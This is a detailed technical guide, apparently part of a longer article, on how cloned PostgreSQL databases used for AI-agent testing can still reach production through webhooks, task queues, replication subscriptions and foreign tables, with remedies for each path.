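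Disabling triggers works best when someone has identified the ones that send requests. `ALTER TABLE orders DISABLE TRIGGER order_shipped` turns off the shop's webhook and leaves the table's other triggers running. Disabling all user-created triggers is quicker, but it may also turn off the ones that keep an audit log or update a customer's total spending. The agent's change would then produce different data on the clone than on production. Neither approach stops the agent from calling `net.http_post` in code it writes itself.

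Setting `session_replication_role` to `replica` turns off ordinary triggers on every table with one command, but it also turns off the triggers PostgreSQL uses to enforce foreign keys, the rules that keep related rows consistent. An agent could then delete a customer who still has orders from the clone, a change that production would reject. The setting normally covers only the session that uses it, so a scheduled job can still fire the webhooks. It works better for loading data that someone has already checked than for testing an agent's changes.

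Revoking rights can easily have no effect. PostgreSQL normally lets every account run a new function through a group called `PUBLIC`, so the agent keeps this right if an administrator revokes it only from the agent's account. Even if the administrator revokes it from both, a trigger can still send requests if its function is marked `SECURITY DEFINER`, because such a function runs with its owner's rights. Supabase uses this setting in its Vault example so that ordinary accounts can insert rows without being able to read the secrets. Where revoking does work, the update fails with a permission error, so the agent can at least tell that something tried to send a request.

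A test receiver is a web service that accepts and records requests without acting on them. Its main advantage is that the triggers, the queue and the worker all run as they do in production. Finding every address to replace is difficult because addresses can be in trigger definitions, function code, ordinary tables, Vault and the commands of scheduled jobs. Requests to an overlooked address go to the real service, so this remedy is safest when network rules also block every destination except the receiver.

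Supabase's debugging examples send requests to Postman Echo, a public service that returns whatever it receives. This is fine for invented data but unsuitable for a clone with real customer data, because a webhook's request contains the whole row before and after the change, and its headers may contain a working key. The team should run its own receiver, which can also return realistic replies. Realistic replies matter most for the http extension, where a trigger may use a value from the reply, such as a delivery price, in the row it writes.

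pg_net's queue can also take the place of a receiver. Supabase explains that the worker serves only one database, which the setting `pg_net.database_name` specifies. If an administrator creates an empty database on the clone's server and points the worker at it, requests from the clone should stay in the queue unsent. The agent can then commit its changes and read exactly what each trigger would have sent, without anyone having to find the addresses first. Supabase doesn't describe this use, so a team should test it with a harmless request.

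On a self-hosted server, the team can put this setting in the configuration file before the clone first starts. A customer of Supabase's hosted service would have to ask support for permission to change it, and could change it only after the restored clone was running. The team can't use this setup to test code that waits for a reply, because none arrive.

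## Application workers that pick up copied tasks

A clone without pg_cron, pg_net or any triggers can still cause emails and charges if someone connects an application to it. Most web applications leave slow work, such as sending an email, to a worker, a program outside the database that repeatedly checks for tasks and runs them. Many teams keep these tasks in an ordinary table in their main database. A clone includes that table, so a worker connected to the clone runs the copied tasks as it would on production.

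Developers often connect an application to a clone on purpose, to test a change. Some use a preview environment, a temporary deployment of the application that runs a proposed change and may include a worker. An agent can also start a worker by accident if the project's usual start command starts both the website and the worker.

### Tasks stored as ordinary rows

Keeping tasks in the database lets an application save an order and its confirmation email in one transaction, so neither is saved without the other. Developers call a table of unsent messages an outbox. A worker reads the outbox, sends each message and marks its row as sent.

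Suppose the shop's outbox contains 300 unsent emails when someone makes a clone. Production's worker sends them within a minute. The clone's rows still have the status "pending", so a worker that starts on the clone the next day sends the same 300 emails again.

Tasks due later add to the total. If the shop takes 500 orders a day and asks each customer for a review 14 days later, about 7,000 review emails are waiting at any time. A worker on a fresh clone sends about 500 a day. On a clone restored from a 14-day-old backup, all 7,000 are already due, so the worker starts sending them immediately. pg_cron skips the runs it missed, but a task queue normally runs overdue tasks because they usually still need doing.

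The clone's tasks also go out of date. If a customer cancels an order an hour after the copy, the shop removes the charge from production's queue but not from the clone's.

An agent can make old tasks active again by changing the table. Suppose it replaces the outbox's `sent_at` column with a `status` column that defaults to "pending", but doesn't mark the old rows as sent. The worker then treats every email the shop has ever queued as pending. Teams use clones to catch this kind of mistake, but if a worker is running on the clone, it will send those emails to customers before the team catches it.

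### How two databases hand out the same task

When several workers share a queue, each has to claim a task so that no other worker takes it. In PostgreSQL, a worker can do this with a row lock:

```sql
begin;

select id, kind, payload
from tasks
where status = 'pending' and run_at <= now()
order by run_at
limit 1
for update skip locked;

-- the worker carries out the task, here number 812

update tasks set status = 'done' where id = 812;
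commit;
```

`FOR UPDATE` locks the row until the transaction ends, and `SKIP LOCKED` skips rows that other workers have locked. If ten workers run this query on one database, each gets a different task. If a worker crashes, PostgreSQL rolls back its transaction and releases the lock, so another worker can take the task.

A lock belongs to a transaction running on one server. Production's transactions don't continue on the clone, so their locks have no effect there, and the clone's locks have no effect on production. Suppose task 812 charges a customer $40:

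| Time | Production | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | A worker locks task 812 and calls the payment service | |
| 12:00:01 | The payment service charges the card | The host makes the copy, in which task 812 is still "pending" |
| 12:00:02 | The worker marks the task "done" and commits | |
| 12:05:00 | | A staging worker locks task 812 and calls the payment service |

Both databases have worked correctly, but the customer has paid $80.

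Some queues record the claim in a column instead of holding a lock while the work runs. The worker sets the task's status to "running", saves its name and the time in the row, commits, and then starts the work. The clone copies this row, including the name of a worker that isn't connected to the clone. These queues usually return a task to "pending" if its worker seems to have died, for example after 30 minutes. Someone who looks for pending tasks right after the copy may find none, even though a worker will pick up the abandoned ones half an hour later.

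### A scheduler on a Neon preview branch

Copied settings can create new tasks even if the queue is empty. A developer with the pseudonym helpful-purple raised this problem on Neon's Discord server in February 2025, in a post called *Preventing production data from scheduling application workflows on preview branch*. The developer's application let users define schedules, which it stored in the database. A scheduler read them at a fixed interval and started the workflows that were due. A branch of production contained the same schedules, so a scheduler in the preview environment would start workflows for real users.

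The developer expected these workflows to fail because they needed credentials from a separate key-value store, which the preview environment didn't have. If the application had kept the credentials in its database, the branch would have copied them and the workflows could have succeeded.

The post seems to have received no replies, but the developer had suggested three possible fixes. One was for the deployment pipeline to delete the schedules immediately after creating a branch. The developer pointed out that this misses branches created in Neon's dashboard. The pipeline would also have to finish deleting the schedules before the scheduler starts, and remove any tasks that production's scheduler had already queued.

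Another option was row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that controls which rows an account can see. The developer wasn't sure how to configure it. If the table has a column that marks test data, these rules would work:

```sql
alter table schedules enable row level security;
create policy live_rows on schedules to app_live using (true);
create policy test_rows on schedules to app_preview using (is_test);
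```

If the team adds these rules to production, every branch later made from its data will include them, even branches created from the dashboard. The rules protect users only if the preview's scheduler logs in as `app_preview`. By default, the table's owner is exempt from the rules, and many applications log in as the owner because the same account runs their migrations.

The developer also considered changing the scheduler's query so that, outside production, it selects only test data. The scheduler would have to get its environment from the deployment's own settings, because a database row containing `environment = 'production'` would also be in the clone. It is safer for the scheduler to default to preview behavior unless a setting identifies the deployment as production. If someone forgets that setting, production's schedules stop, which people will notice quickly, but no clone starts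 them by mistake.

A team can also use the copied data to detect a clone. The team stores production's server address in a table, and the scheduler compares it with the address it has connected to. If the two differ, as they do on a clone with its own address, the scheduler stops. This works however the clone was made, but when production moves to a new address, the production scheduler also stops until someone updates the row.

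### When an idempotency key prevents a second charge

Payment services use idempotency keys to guard against repeated requests, and these keys can also help with clones. An application sends a key with each request so that the service can recognize a repeat. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of the company's API saves its reply to the first request with a given key. If the same request arrives again, Stripe returns the saved reply without charging the card a second time.

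This protects the shop's customer if the application creates the key when it queues the task and stores the key in the task's row. The clone then has the same key, so the staging worker's request for task 812 gets production's saved reply and the customer pays $40 once. If each worker instead generates a random key just before calling Stripe, the two requests have different keys and the customer pays twice.

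A stored key doesn't guarantee that Stripe charges the right amount. Suppose the task is a $40 renewal due on Friday, and an agent testing on the clone has converted the amount from dollars to cents without changing the worker. If the clone's worker runs first, it charges the customer $4,000. Production's worker then sends the same key with the correct amount, and Stripe returns an error because the amount differs from the first request. The customer has been charged $4,000 once, and production has recorded a failed payment.

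Keys based on order numbers can also collide. A clone copies the counters that PostgreSQL uses to number new rows, so both databases may create an order 5532 for different customers. If the key is `charge-5532` and the clone's request reaches Stripe first, Stripe rejects production's request, so a test order can block a real payment. A random key stored with each task avoids the collision.

The protection also expires. Stripe's *API v2 overview* gives a limit of 30 days for the newer version of its API, although its example of a card charge uses version 1. Adyen's *API idempotency* promises at least seven days, while Nuvei's *idempotency support* gives only fifteen minutes. The following table shows whether a stored key would still work, depending on the time between production's request and the clone's:

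| Service | Key lasts | After 5 minutes | After 12 hours | After 3 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, version 1 | At least 24 hours | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Stripe, version 2 | 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adyen | At least 7 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Nuvei | 15 minutes | Yes | No | No | No |

A clone restored from an old backup is therefore more likely to charge customers twice than a fresh one.

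The key also works only if both requests reach the same part of the service. Adyen recognizes keys across a whole company account but doesn't compare them between its regional endpoints. If production and the clone call endpoints in different regions, a stored key won't prevent the second charge.

Version 2 of Stripe's API recognizes a repeated idempotency key only within the same account or sandbox (an isolated test environment), so a test request from a clone can't interfere with a live request that uses the same key. Stripe doesn't state an equivalent rule for version 1. If test and live requests shared keys there, production could receive the saved reply to a test charge and record a payment that never happened. A team can check whether keys are shared by creating a customer with the same key in both environments and comparing the replies.

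Version 2 also tries a failed request again, whereas version 1 returns the saved error. A worker on a clone could therefore complete a payout that failed in production, even if the shop has since paid the recipient another way.

None of this helps if the receiving service doesn't check for repeats. An ordinary mail server, for instance, will normally deliver the same message twice if it receives it twice.

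### Platform rules for scheduled functions

Some hosts don't run scheduled work in previews. Netlify, which hosts websites and the small programs behind them, includes scheduled functions in Deploy Previews and branch deploys but runs them automatically only on the published version of a site. If the Neon user's scheduler had been a Netlify scheduled function, the preview would not have started workflows by itself.

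Developers can still start the function by hand, either with the "Run now" button that Netlify suggests for testing in a preview or with a command-line tool on their own computers. If the preview uses a cloned database, one click may process every pending task the function finds. Netlify limits each scheduled run to 30 seconds, but a function that sends ten emails per second can send 300 in that time.

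Netlify's *data changes* says people can work on a database branch without worrying that "an agent run" will leak into production. Like Neon's promise of isolation, this is true of the stored data but not of emails that a function sends.

Neon lets teams run functions beside the database. According to Neon, each branch runs its own copy of them against its own data. Function Triggers start the functions on a schedule or when someone uploads a file. Neon's *We're building backends* says a child branch will "feel exactly like production" to a developer. That makes tests more realistic, but the branch also has working code that can send emails.

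An inherited schedule may be off on the child branch. Neon's *Update a trigger* explains that editing an inherited trigger creates a separate version for the child, which "remains disabled" unless the request enables it. The word "remains" suggests that inherited triggers are off before anyone edits them, but Neon doesn't say so directly. A team can check by scheduling a harmless function on the parent, creating a branch, and seeing whether the function runs there.

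Unlike inherited triggers, new ones are enabled by default, according to Neon's *Create a trigger*. An agent that creates a replacement instead of editing the inherited trigger therefore gets an active schedule. Disabling the trigger prevents future runs but doesn't cancel any that Neon has already committed to deliver. Both parts of the API are in beta, so these rules may change.

For tasks that need retries, Neon recommends pairing functions with an outside queue such as Inngest or Upstash QStash. A database branch doesn't copy the tasks in such a queue, and the branch's functions have their own addresses, so existing tasks should still go to production's functions. But an application on the branch can add new tasks if it has the credentials for production's queue, and the queue may deliver them to production. With an outside queue, the shop could also no longer save an order and its email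 in one transaction.

### Workers that the platform doesn't start

Netlify's and Neon's rules apply only to the schedules those companies run. If an agent runs `node worker.js` in a terminal with the clone's connection details, the worker claims tasks even if the platform's schedules are off. So does a worker that a developer left running in a container. The rules also don't affect a pg_cron job inside the clone, which can add tasks to the queue or do the work itself.

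The queue table is a better place to stop the copied tasks, because every worker has to read it. Before giving anyone the clone's connection details, the team can cancel the unfinished tasks:

```sql
update tasks set status = 'cancelled'
where status in ('pending', 'running');
```

If the table has a webhook, the team should disable it first, since this update would fire it. The team also needs to separately switch off schedules that create new tasks. The worker can then run normally on tasks that the team adds with invented recipients.

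If the clone doesn't need a worker, the team can revoke the worker account's right to update the table. `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` requires that right, so the worker gets a permission error when it tries to claim a task. A worker that logs in as a superuser can still claim tasks.

Cancelling the copied tasks doesn't prevent the agent from creating new ones. If the agent uses the application to mark a real customer's order as shipped, the application may queue an email to that customer, and the worker will send it. The worker therefore also needs a test mail server and test payment credentials, even if the queue was empty at the start.

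## Replication subscriptions that connect to the original publisher

A clone can take data meant for production even with no application attached. In PostgreSQL's logical replication, one database (the subscriber) uses a subscription to continuously pull changed rows from another (the publisher). A clone of a subscriber contains the same subscription and tries to connect to the same publisher.

Suppose the shop's warehouse has its own PostgreSQL database, which publishes a table of stock levels. The shop's production database subscribes to that table so the website can show what is available. An agent then gets a physical copy of the production database. The warehouse's publisher was set up for one subscriber but now has two, production and the clone.

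### What the clone copies

PostgreSQL's *pg_subscription* describes the system table that contains subscriptions, including three columns that explain what happens on a clone. `subconninfo` contains the connection string, with the publisher's address and possibly a plain-text password. `subslotname` contains the name of a replication slot on the publisher, and `subenabled` records whether the subscription is enabled. In PostgreSQL's development version, a subscription can take its connection details from a foreign server instead, so one with an empty `subconninfo` may still have a publisher to connect to.

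A replication slot is the publisher's record of how far one subscriber has read. It also makes the publisher keep the changes that the subscriber hasn't confirmed. According to PostgreSQL's *Subscription*, each subscription receives its changes through one slot, which by default has the same name as the subscription. Cloning copies the slot's name, but the slot stays on the publisher, so production and the clone both try to use `stock_feed`.

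On the subscriber, a background worker called the launcher starts an apply worker for each enabled subscription. The apply worker connects to the publisher and writes the incoming changes to the subscriber's tables. Kuroda (2024) points out in *pg_createsubscriber* that a standby doesn't run these workers. A standby can therefore contain an unused subscription for years, then connect to the publisher as soon as someone promotes it to make a clone.

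The system table covers every database on the server, so one query lists all the subscriptions:

```sql
select d.datname, s.subname, s.subenabled, s.subslotname
from pg_subscription s
join pg_database d on d.oid = s.subdbid;
```

A logical copy is safer because its subscriptions start out inactive, and pg_dump skips them if the account making the dump isn't a superuser. But an inactive subscription can still contain the name of production's slot. When PostgreSQL creates an inactive subscription, it prints a hint to create a slot, enable the subscription and refresh it. An agent that follows the hint will find that the slot already exists. If it enables the subscription anyway, the clone will compete with production for that slot.

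On a clone built from migrations, `CREATE SUBSCRIPTION` normally tries to create a new slot and fails if production's slot has the same name. If the name is free, the clone gets its own slot and doesn't interfere with production, but the slot stays on the publisher after someone deletes the clone. The publisher then keeps changes for a subscriber that no longer exists, and its disk can fill up.

### How the clone takes over the slot

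Only one subscriber can use a slot at a time. While production is connected, the clone's apply worker gets a "slot is active" error, exits and retries about five seconds later. These retries fill the clone's log with errors but don't take any changes from production.

The trouble starts when production disconnects, for example because of a restart or a network fault. The timeline below assumes that the warehouse makes 40 changes a minute, and it uses the number of each change as its log position. Real log positions look like `0/19404D0` and are byte positions in the publisher's write-ahead log.

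| Time | Event | Production's position | Clone's position | Slot's confirmed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Someone copies production | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 09:30:00 | Production shuts down for an update | 2,200 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| 09:30:04 | The clone requests everything after 1,000, but the publisher starts after 2,200 | 2,200 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| 09:31:00 | Production is running again but finds the slot in use | 2,200 | 2,240 | 2,240 |
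| 10:00:00 | Someone deletes the clone | 2,200 | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| 10:00:05 | Production requests everything after 2,200, but the publisher starts after 3,400 | 2,200 | | 3,400 |

Production never receives changes 2,201 to 3,400. The clone receives them but misses changes 1,001 to 2,200, so neither database has a complete set.

If one clone retries every five seconds, almost any interruption longer than that gives it a chance to connect first. With 20 clones, one tries every quarter of a second on average, so even a very short interruption may be enough.

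The clone deprives production of changes only if it can apply them. PostgreSQL matches columns by name, so if the agent has renamed a column in the stock table, the clone's worker will fail when a change for that table arrives. Production can still receive the change later because the worker won't have confirmed it. A clone that the agent has barely modified is therefore the most likely to cause a gap in production's data.

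The takeover can also weaken the guarantee of synchronous replication, in which the publisher waits for a named standby to confirm each transaction before reporting it as committed. A subscription can act as that standby and uses its own name by default. The clone's subscription has the same name, so the publisher may accept the clone's confirmation as if production had saved the data.

### Whether production really misses the changes

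When a subscriber connects, it sends the publisher the log position to start from. PostgreSQL's *Streaming Replication Protocol* explains that the publisher starts either there or at the slot's confirmed position, "whichever is greater". If production requests position 2,200 and the slot's confirmed position is 3,400, the publisher sends only what comes after 3,400. The PostgreSQL manual also says that different receivers can use one slot at different times, each continuing where the last one stopped.

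PostgreSQL's developers debated this rule in *Question about StartLogicalReplication() error path* (2021). Jeff Davis argued that the publisher should return an error instead of skipping ahead, because skipping could lead to "silently missing data". Other developers defended the rule because subscribers often confirm a position without storing it, when the log up to that point contained nothing for them. If the publisher required an exact match, subscribers would have to save their position far more often, which would slow them down. Robert Haas added that, as far as he knew, nobody had complained about the rule before.

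Amit Kapila argued in the same discussion that PostgreSQL's own subscriber wouldn't lose data in the crash that Davis described, because it confirms only changes it has safely stored. His argument holds when only one subscriber uses the slot, but not when a clone shares it, because the clone confirms changes that it has stored and production hasn't.

The developers kept the rule. Davis's *Improve documentation for START_REPLICATION ... LOGICAL* described it in the manual and made the publisher record each skip in its normal log. The log entry is useful after an accident, but it doesn't prove that data was lost, since the publisher also writes it when a subscriber had nothing to store.

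In the shop's case, later updates would repair some of the damage. Each update contains the row's new values, so the next sale of a popular product corrects its stock level on the website. A product that rarely sells could show the wrong level for months. If the warehouse added a product during the gap, production has no row for it, so later updates to that product change nothing.

Requesting the missing changes again won't recover them for production. A reply in the mailing-list thread *Replication slot WAL reservation* advises treating everything before a confirmed position as unavailable. The shop would have to compare the two stock tables and copy the differences, or empty production's table and copy all the rows again from the publisher.

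An administrator who suspects a takeover can run this query on the publisher to see which address is using each slot:

```sql
select s.slot_name, s.confirmed_flush_lsn, r.client_addr
from pg_replication_slots s
left join pg_stat_replication r on r.pid = s.active_pid;
```

A publisher can also prevent a takeover by accepting replication connections only from production's address, as long as the clone connects from a different one. A Neon branch may not, because Neon uses three to six addresses per region for all outgoing connections, so a branch and its parent can look the same to an outside publisher.

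### Dropping the subscription can stop production's replication

An agent that sees the clone's log filling with replication errors might try to remove the subscription with the obvious command, `DROP SUBSCRIPTION stock_feed`. According to PostgreSQL's *DROP SUBSCRIPTION*, this command normally connects to the publisher and tries to drop the replication slot as well, so that the publisher stops keeping changes for a subscriber that no longer exists. When run on a clone, the command would try to drop a slot that belongs to production.

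If production is disconnected when the agent runs `DROP SUBSCRIPTION` on the clone, the publisher can drop the slot immediately. If production is connected, the slot is in use, and the replication protocol's command for dropping it returns an error by default. With the `WAIT` option, that command waits until the slot is free. `DROP SUBSCRIPTION` appears to use this option, so the agent's command would hang, and the publisher would drop the slot the next time production disconnected, which could be hours later. A team can check this with two test databases and a copy of the subscriber.

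Once the slot is gone, production gets an error each time it tries to connect. This is easier to notice than a gap but just as hard to repair, because the publisher no longer keeps the changes that production hasn't received, and a new slot doesn't bring them back. The shop has to copy the table again.

`DROP SUBSCRIPTION` cannot run inside a PostgreSQL transaction block if the subscription has a slot, so an agent told to try everything in a transaction and roll it back will get an error. The agent should treat the error as a warning, because running the command outside the transaction can drop production's slot, which a rollback cannot restore.

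The manual gives a safer sequence for cases where the publisher can't be reached, and the same sequence works on a clone:

```sql
alter subscription stock_feed disable;
alter subscription stock_feed set (slot_name = none);
drop subscription stock_feed;
```

The first command stops the clone from using the slot. The second removes the slot's name from the clone's subscription without contacting the publisher. The third can then delete the subscription without trying to drop production's main slot. The commands have to run in the database that contains the subscription, so the earlier query lists the database's name.

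After the first command, the disabled subscription does nothing by itself, but it still contains the slot's name, so the agent could later affect production by enabling or dropping it. If the team wants to keep the subscription's definition on the clone for reference, it should at least run the second command too.

Deleting a clone's server and files sends nothing to the publisher, so a team can delete the clone without dropping its subscriptions first.

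### Unfinished table copies

The safer sequence still has one gap. When a subscription is new, production first copies the existing rows of each published table. During this stage, PostgreSQL may create a temporary table-synchronization slot on the publisher for each table, and drops it when the table has caught up.

The slot's name combines the subscription's internal number, the table's internal number and the server's system identifier. A physical copy has the same three values as production, so it can compute the exact names of production's temporary slots. If someone makes the clone while production is still copying a table, the clone's records also show that table as unfinished.

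Kapila's *Doc* (2026), a July correction to PostgreSQL's manual, states that `DROP SUBSCRIPTION` may still connect to the publisher when `slot_name` is `NONE`, to drop table-synchronization slots if a table has not finished synchronizing. The manual used to say that the command would do nothing on the remote server in this case. The developers applied the correction to the manuals for all versions back to 14.

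If the command drops one of these slots, production may have to start copying that table again. An administrator can look for unfinished tables on the clone before dropping anything:

```sql
select srrelid::regclass, srsubstate
from pg_subscription_rel
where srsubstate <> 'r';
```

The letter `r` means a table is ready. If the query returns no rows, the clone has no temporary slots to look for. The query covers only the current database, so the administrator has to repeat it in each database that has a subscription.

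If there are unfinished tables, the safest approach is to block the clone's connection to the publisher before running the three commands. PostgreSQL's *Test 20210112 DropSubscription warning* (2021) describes a test of almost this situation, in which a developer paused a table copy, shut down the publisher, disabled the subscription, set its slot name to `NONE` and dropped it. The expected result was that the drop command would finish with a warning and leave the temporary slots on the publisher.

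When the subscription is on a clone, the slots left on the publisher belong to production, which still needs them, so nobody should drop them. The manual tells administrators to drop leftover slots by hand so that they don't fill the publisher's disk, but this advice is wrong for a clone. An agent that reads the warning and follows the manual could cause the damage that the blocked connection had prevented.

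### Neon's branches

Neon's branches used to have this problem too. In an older edition of its documentation, Neon warned that a child branch duplicated its parent's subscriptions, which could cause errors about a slot already in use. If the parent's compute was suspended, the child could take over as the subscriber and leave a gap in the parent's data.

On Neon, a takeover could happen in normal use, without a fault, because Neon by default suspends a compute after five minutes of inactivity. Neon keeps a publisher's compute running while a subscriber is connected, but it doesn't do this for a compute that only receives changes. A parent with no queries could therefore be suspended while an agent was working on the child.

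Neon told customers to promptly disable, detach and drop the duplicate subscriptions with the same three commands. It acknowledged that a gap could still occur if the parent was suspended before the customer disabled the child's subscription. The customer had to start the child's compute to run the commands, and starting it also started the copied subscription.

Neon's current documentation says that when a customer creates, resets or restores a child branch, Neon drops inherited subscriptions before the child's compute starts. A 2025 patch is meant to keep this removal from affecting the parent's table-synchronization slots, which Neon's guide to logical replication doesn't discuss.

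The stock table on a Neon branch therefore stays as it was when the customer made the branch. This is acceptable for most tests and often helpful, because rows don't change while the agent is working. If a team wants to test replication, it should set up a separate test publisher and subscribe the branch to it. Neon's rule covers only inherited subscriptions, so an agent could still create a new one that connects to the real publisher.

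### The same problem in PostgreSQL's own tool

PostgreSQL's developers met the same problem in pg_createsubscriber, a tool introduced in version 17. It converts a standby into a subscriber of its former primary server (PostgreSQL, *pg_createsubscriber*). This saves time on large databases because the standby doesn't need to copy the data again.

In May 2024, while version 17 was still in preparation, Lane's *State of pg_createsubscriber* (2024) questioned whether the tool was ready. Shlok Kyal replied with a test on three servers. N3 published changes to N1, and N2 was N1's standby. N2 therefore contained a copy of N1's subscription to N3 but didn't use the subscription while it was a standby.

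When Kyal converted N2 with the tool and started it, N2 tried to connect to N3. It retried about every five seconds, and its log repeatedly showed that N1 was using the slot. Kyal added that if N1 went down, N2 would take over the slot and N1 would be unable to reconnect when it returned. N1 corresponds to the shop's production database and N2 to the agent's clone.

The developers disagreed about what the tool should do with the old subscriptions. Haas suggested leaving them alone, because the tool couldn't determine what the user wanted and the user could drop them. He then proposed disabling them so that nothing would happen until the user decided. Kapila thought leaving them active would confuse users, since the errors could appear while the tool was still running. He considered both dropping and disabling reasonable, but pointed out that users who wanted to keep an old subscription would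 need to do more than enable it again.

The developers chose to drop the subscriptions, but they had to do it before the converted server could connect. Kuroda's first patch changed the subscription on the primary, let the change reach the standby, dropped the subscription there and restored the setting on the primary. Kapila objected that this could interrupt the primary's own replication. Another developer, Vignesh C, noticed that the patch would switch on subscriptions that had been off.

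The final version starts the converted server with `max_logical_replication_workers = 0`, so that none of its replication workers run, and then drops the old subscriptions. Kyal confirmed on Linux and Windows that this fixed the problem. Kapila's *Drop pre-existing subscriptions from the converted subscriber* attributes the change to the risk that the old workers would receive "unwarranted data" or fail to connect. The change went into version 17.

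pg_upgrade, the tool that moves a server to a new major version, also keeps the replication launcher from starting during an upgrade in recent versions. Its purpose is different. If a worker applied more changes after pg_upgrade had copied the subscriber's recorded position, the data files and that position might no longer match.

A team that runs its own clones can add the same setting, `max_logical_replication_workers = 0`, to the configuration file before a clone first starts. The clone then can't take production's slot, and the team can remove the subscriptions without hurrying. PostgreSQL reads this setting only at startup, so an agent can't undo it by reloading the configuration.

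The setting doesn't make `DROP SUBSCRIPTION` safe. The session that runs the command makes the connection to the publisher, and it doesn't need a replication worker to do so. The following table compares the available measures:

| Measure | Can it be in place before the clone starts? | Stops the clone from taking the slot | Stops `DROP SUBSCRIPTION` from dropping the main slot | Protects table-synchronization slots |
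|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the subscription | Only by changing production before the copy | Yes | No | No |
| Disable it and set `slot_name` to `NONE` | Only by changing production before the copy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Set `max_logical_replication_workers` to 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Block the connection to the publisher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the connection to the publisher is blocked, `DROP SUBSCRIPTION` fails unless someone has first disabled the subscription and removed its slot name. The failure doesn't harm production, but an agent may respond by asking for network access. It is better to remove the subscriptions before the agent starts.

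### A clone of the publisher

Cloning the warehouse's database instead poses less risk to other systems. In logical replication, subscribers connect to the publisher, so the clone doesn't contact them. The shop's production database still has the original publisher's address and continues to receive changes from it, so an agent can alter stock levels on the clone without affecting the website.

A subscriber can receive the clone's changes if someone connects it to the clone. For example, a preview environment might start a second copy of a program that reads database changes and sends them to the company's reporting system. If that copy reads from the clone, the agent's test data ends up in the reports. The same can happen if an administrator moves the original publisher's network name to the clone.

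Slots on the clone can cause a different problem. A copy made with pg_basebackup has no slots, because pg_basebackup leaves the directory for them empty. A snapshot of the whole disk can include them. A promoted standby may also have slots, because PostgreSQL can keep copies of them on standbys so that replication continues after a failure.

No subscriber reads from these copied slots, but they still make the clone keep old log files. If the agent's tests write 5 GB of log an hour, an unused slot can retain about 40 GB after eight hours. The clone's disk may eventually fill up, which would make the tests fail. An administrator who has checked that the session is connected to the clone can drop the slots with `pg_drop_replication_slot` without affecting the original publisher. When `pg_createsubscriber` converts a standby, it drops only the copied slots meant for failover.

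Neon removes inactive slots after about 40 hours, which limits the problem on its publishers. Restoring a Neon branch deletes all of that branch's slots immediately. This is useful on a test branch, but if the shop's warehouse restores its main branch, production loses its slot and someone has to set up replication again.

A copied synchronous-replication setting can also make the clone seem broken. If the clone waits for a subscriber's confirmation and no subscriber is connected, the agent's first commit will hang. The administrator should clear `synchronous_standby_names` on the clone rather than connect production's subscriber to make the commit finish.

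## Foreign tables that write to other databases and services

A foreign table looks like a local table, but its rows are in another database or a web service, which PostgreSQL reaches through an extension called a foreign data wrapper. An agent on a clone can therefore change real data with an ordinary `UPDATE`.

### The three objects behind a foreign table

Suppose the shop holds stock for unpaid orders by adding rows to a `reservations` table in the warehouse's database. It uses postgres_fdw, the wrapper for other PostgreSQL databases, which needs three objects:

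```sql
create server warehouse foreign data wrapper postgres_fdw
  options (host 'warehouse.shop.example', dbname 'stock');

create user mapping for app server warehouse
  options (user 'shop_writer', password 'example');

create foreign table reservations (id bigint, product_id bigint, status text)
  server warehouse options (schema_name 'public', table_name 'reservations');
```

The foreign server stores the warehouse's address. The user mapping stores the login, so the shop's `app` account connects as `shop_writer`. The foreign table lists the columns and names the remote table. According to PostgreSQL's *postgres_fdw* documentation, the local and remote names can differ, so a table called `holds` on the clone might be `reservations` in the warehouse.

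PostgreSQL keeps all three objects in its system tables, so a physical copy includes them and the password. They work as soon as a Supabase restore completes. A clone built from migrations has only those the migrations create. If a team leaves the user mapping out of the migrations because it contains a password, the foreign table exists but can't connect.

pg_dump exports the definitions and normally leaves the remote rows out. Its `--include-foreign-data` switch adds them, which is risky for a clone. Loading that dump copies the rows into the foreign table, so PostgreSQL tries to insert them into the warehouse's real table a second time.

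A foreign table can also connect a clone to the production server it came from. An ordinary PostgreSQL query can't combine tables from two databases, even on one server, so some teams link their databases with postgres_fdw. Suppose the shop's server has one database for orders and another for accounts, and the orders database links to accounts through the address `db.shop.example`. A physical copy contains both databases, but the link in the copied orders database still points to the production accounts database. An agent that updates an account through the link and then checks the clone's accounts database will find no change. It may conclude that the update failed and try again.

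### From a local UPDATE to a remote one

Suppose an agent is testing a rule that releases unpaid stock, and runs this on the clone:

```sql
update reservations set status = 'expired' where status = 'held';
```

PostgreSQL finds the foreign server and the user mapping, logs in to the warehouse's database and opens a transaction there. It then sends roughly this statement:

```sql
UPDATE public.reservations SET status = 'expired' WHERE ((status = 'held'))
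```

The warehouse's server runs the statement on its own rows, with `shop_writer`'s rights. The agent sees only the usual count of updated rows.

PostgreSQL can send the whole statement because it is simple. It can't if the statement joins a local table, the foreign table has its own row-level triggers, or the condition uses a function such as `now()`, whose result changes over time. In those cases, the clone fetches and locks the remote rows that might match, then sends a separate update for each row it changes.

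When postgres_fdw updates a remote table row by row, it can change the wrong rows if the table is partitioned, or split into smaller tables. It identifies each row by its physical position, but rows in different partitions can have the same position. *[BUG] DELETE/UPDATE more than one row in partitioned foreign table* (Malakhov and Awekar, 2026) proposes a fix, which was still under review in November 2026.

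An agent can put `EXPLAIN VERBOSE` in front of a statement to see what PostgreSQL would send to the foreign server, without running the statement. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` isn't safe for this because it runs the statement.

### What commit and rollback do to the remote transaction

Normally, if the agent commits, PostgreSQL commits in the warehouse too, and if the agent rolls back, the reservations return to "held". PostgreSQL also creates a remote savepoint for each local one, so a partial rollback also applies in the warehouse. If the agent sends the update without `BEGIN`, both databases commit as soon as it succeeds.

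The warehouse's rows stay locked until the agent ends the transaction. If the agent spends four minutes studying the result before it rolls back, warehouse staff can't change those reservations during that time. The same delay on the clone's own tables would affect nobody else.

Rolling back also doesn't undo everything the remote statement caused. As on the clone, it cancels requests that the warehouse's triggers make through pg_net but not those they make through the http extension. Numbers that the warehouse's counters gave to new rows stay used, which leaves harmless gaps. Any login trigger on the warehouse runs when someone connects and finishes before the remote transaction begins, so anything it wrote remains.

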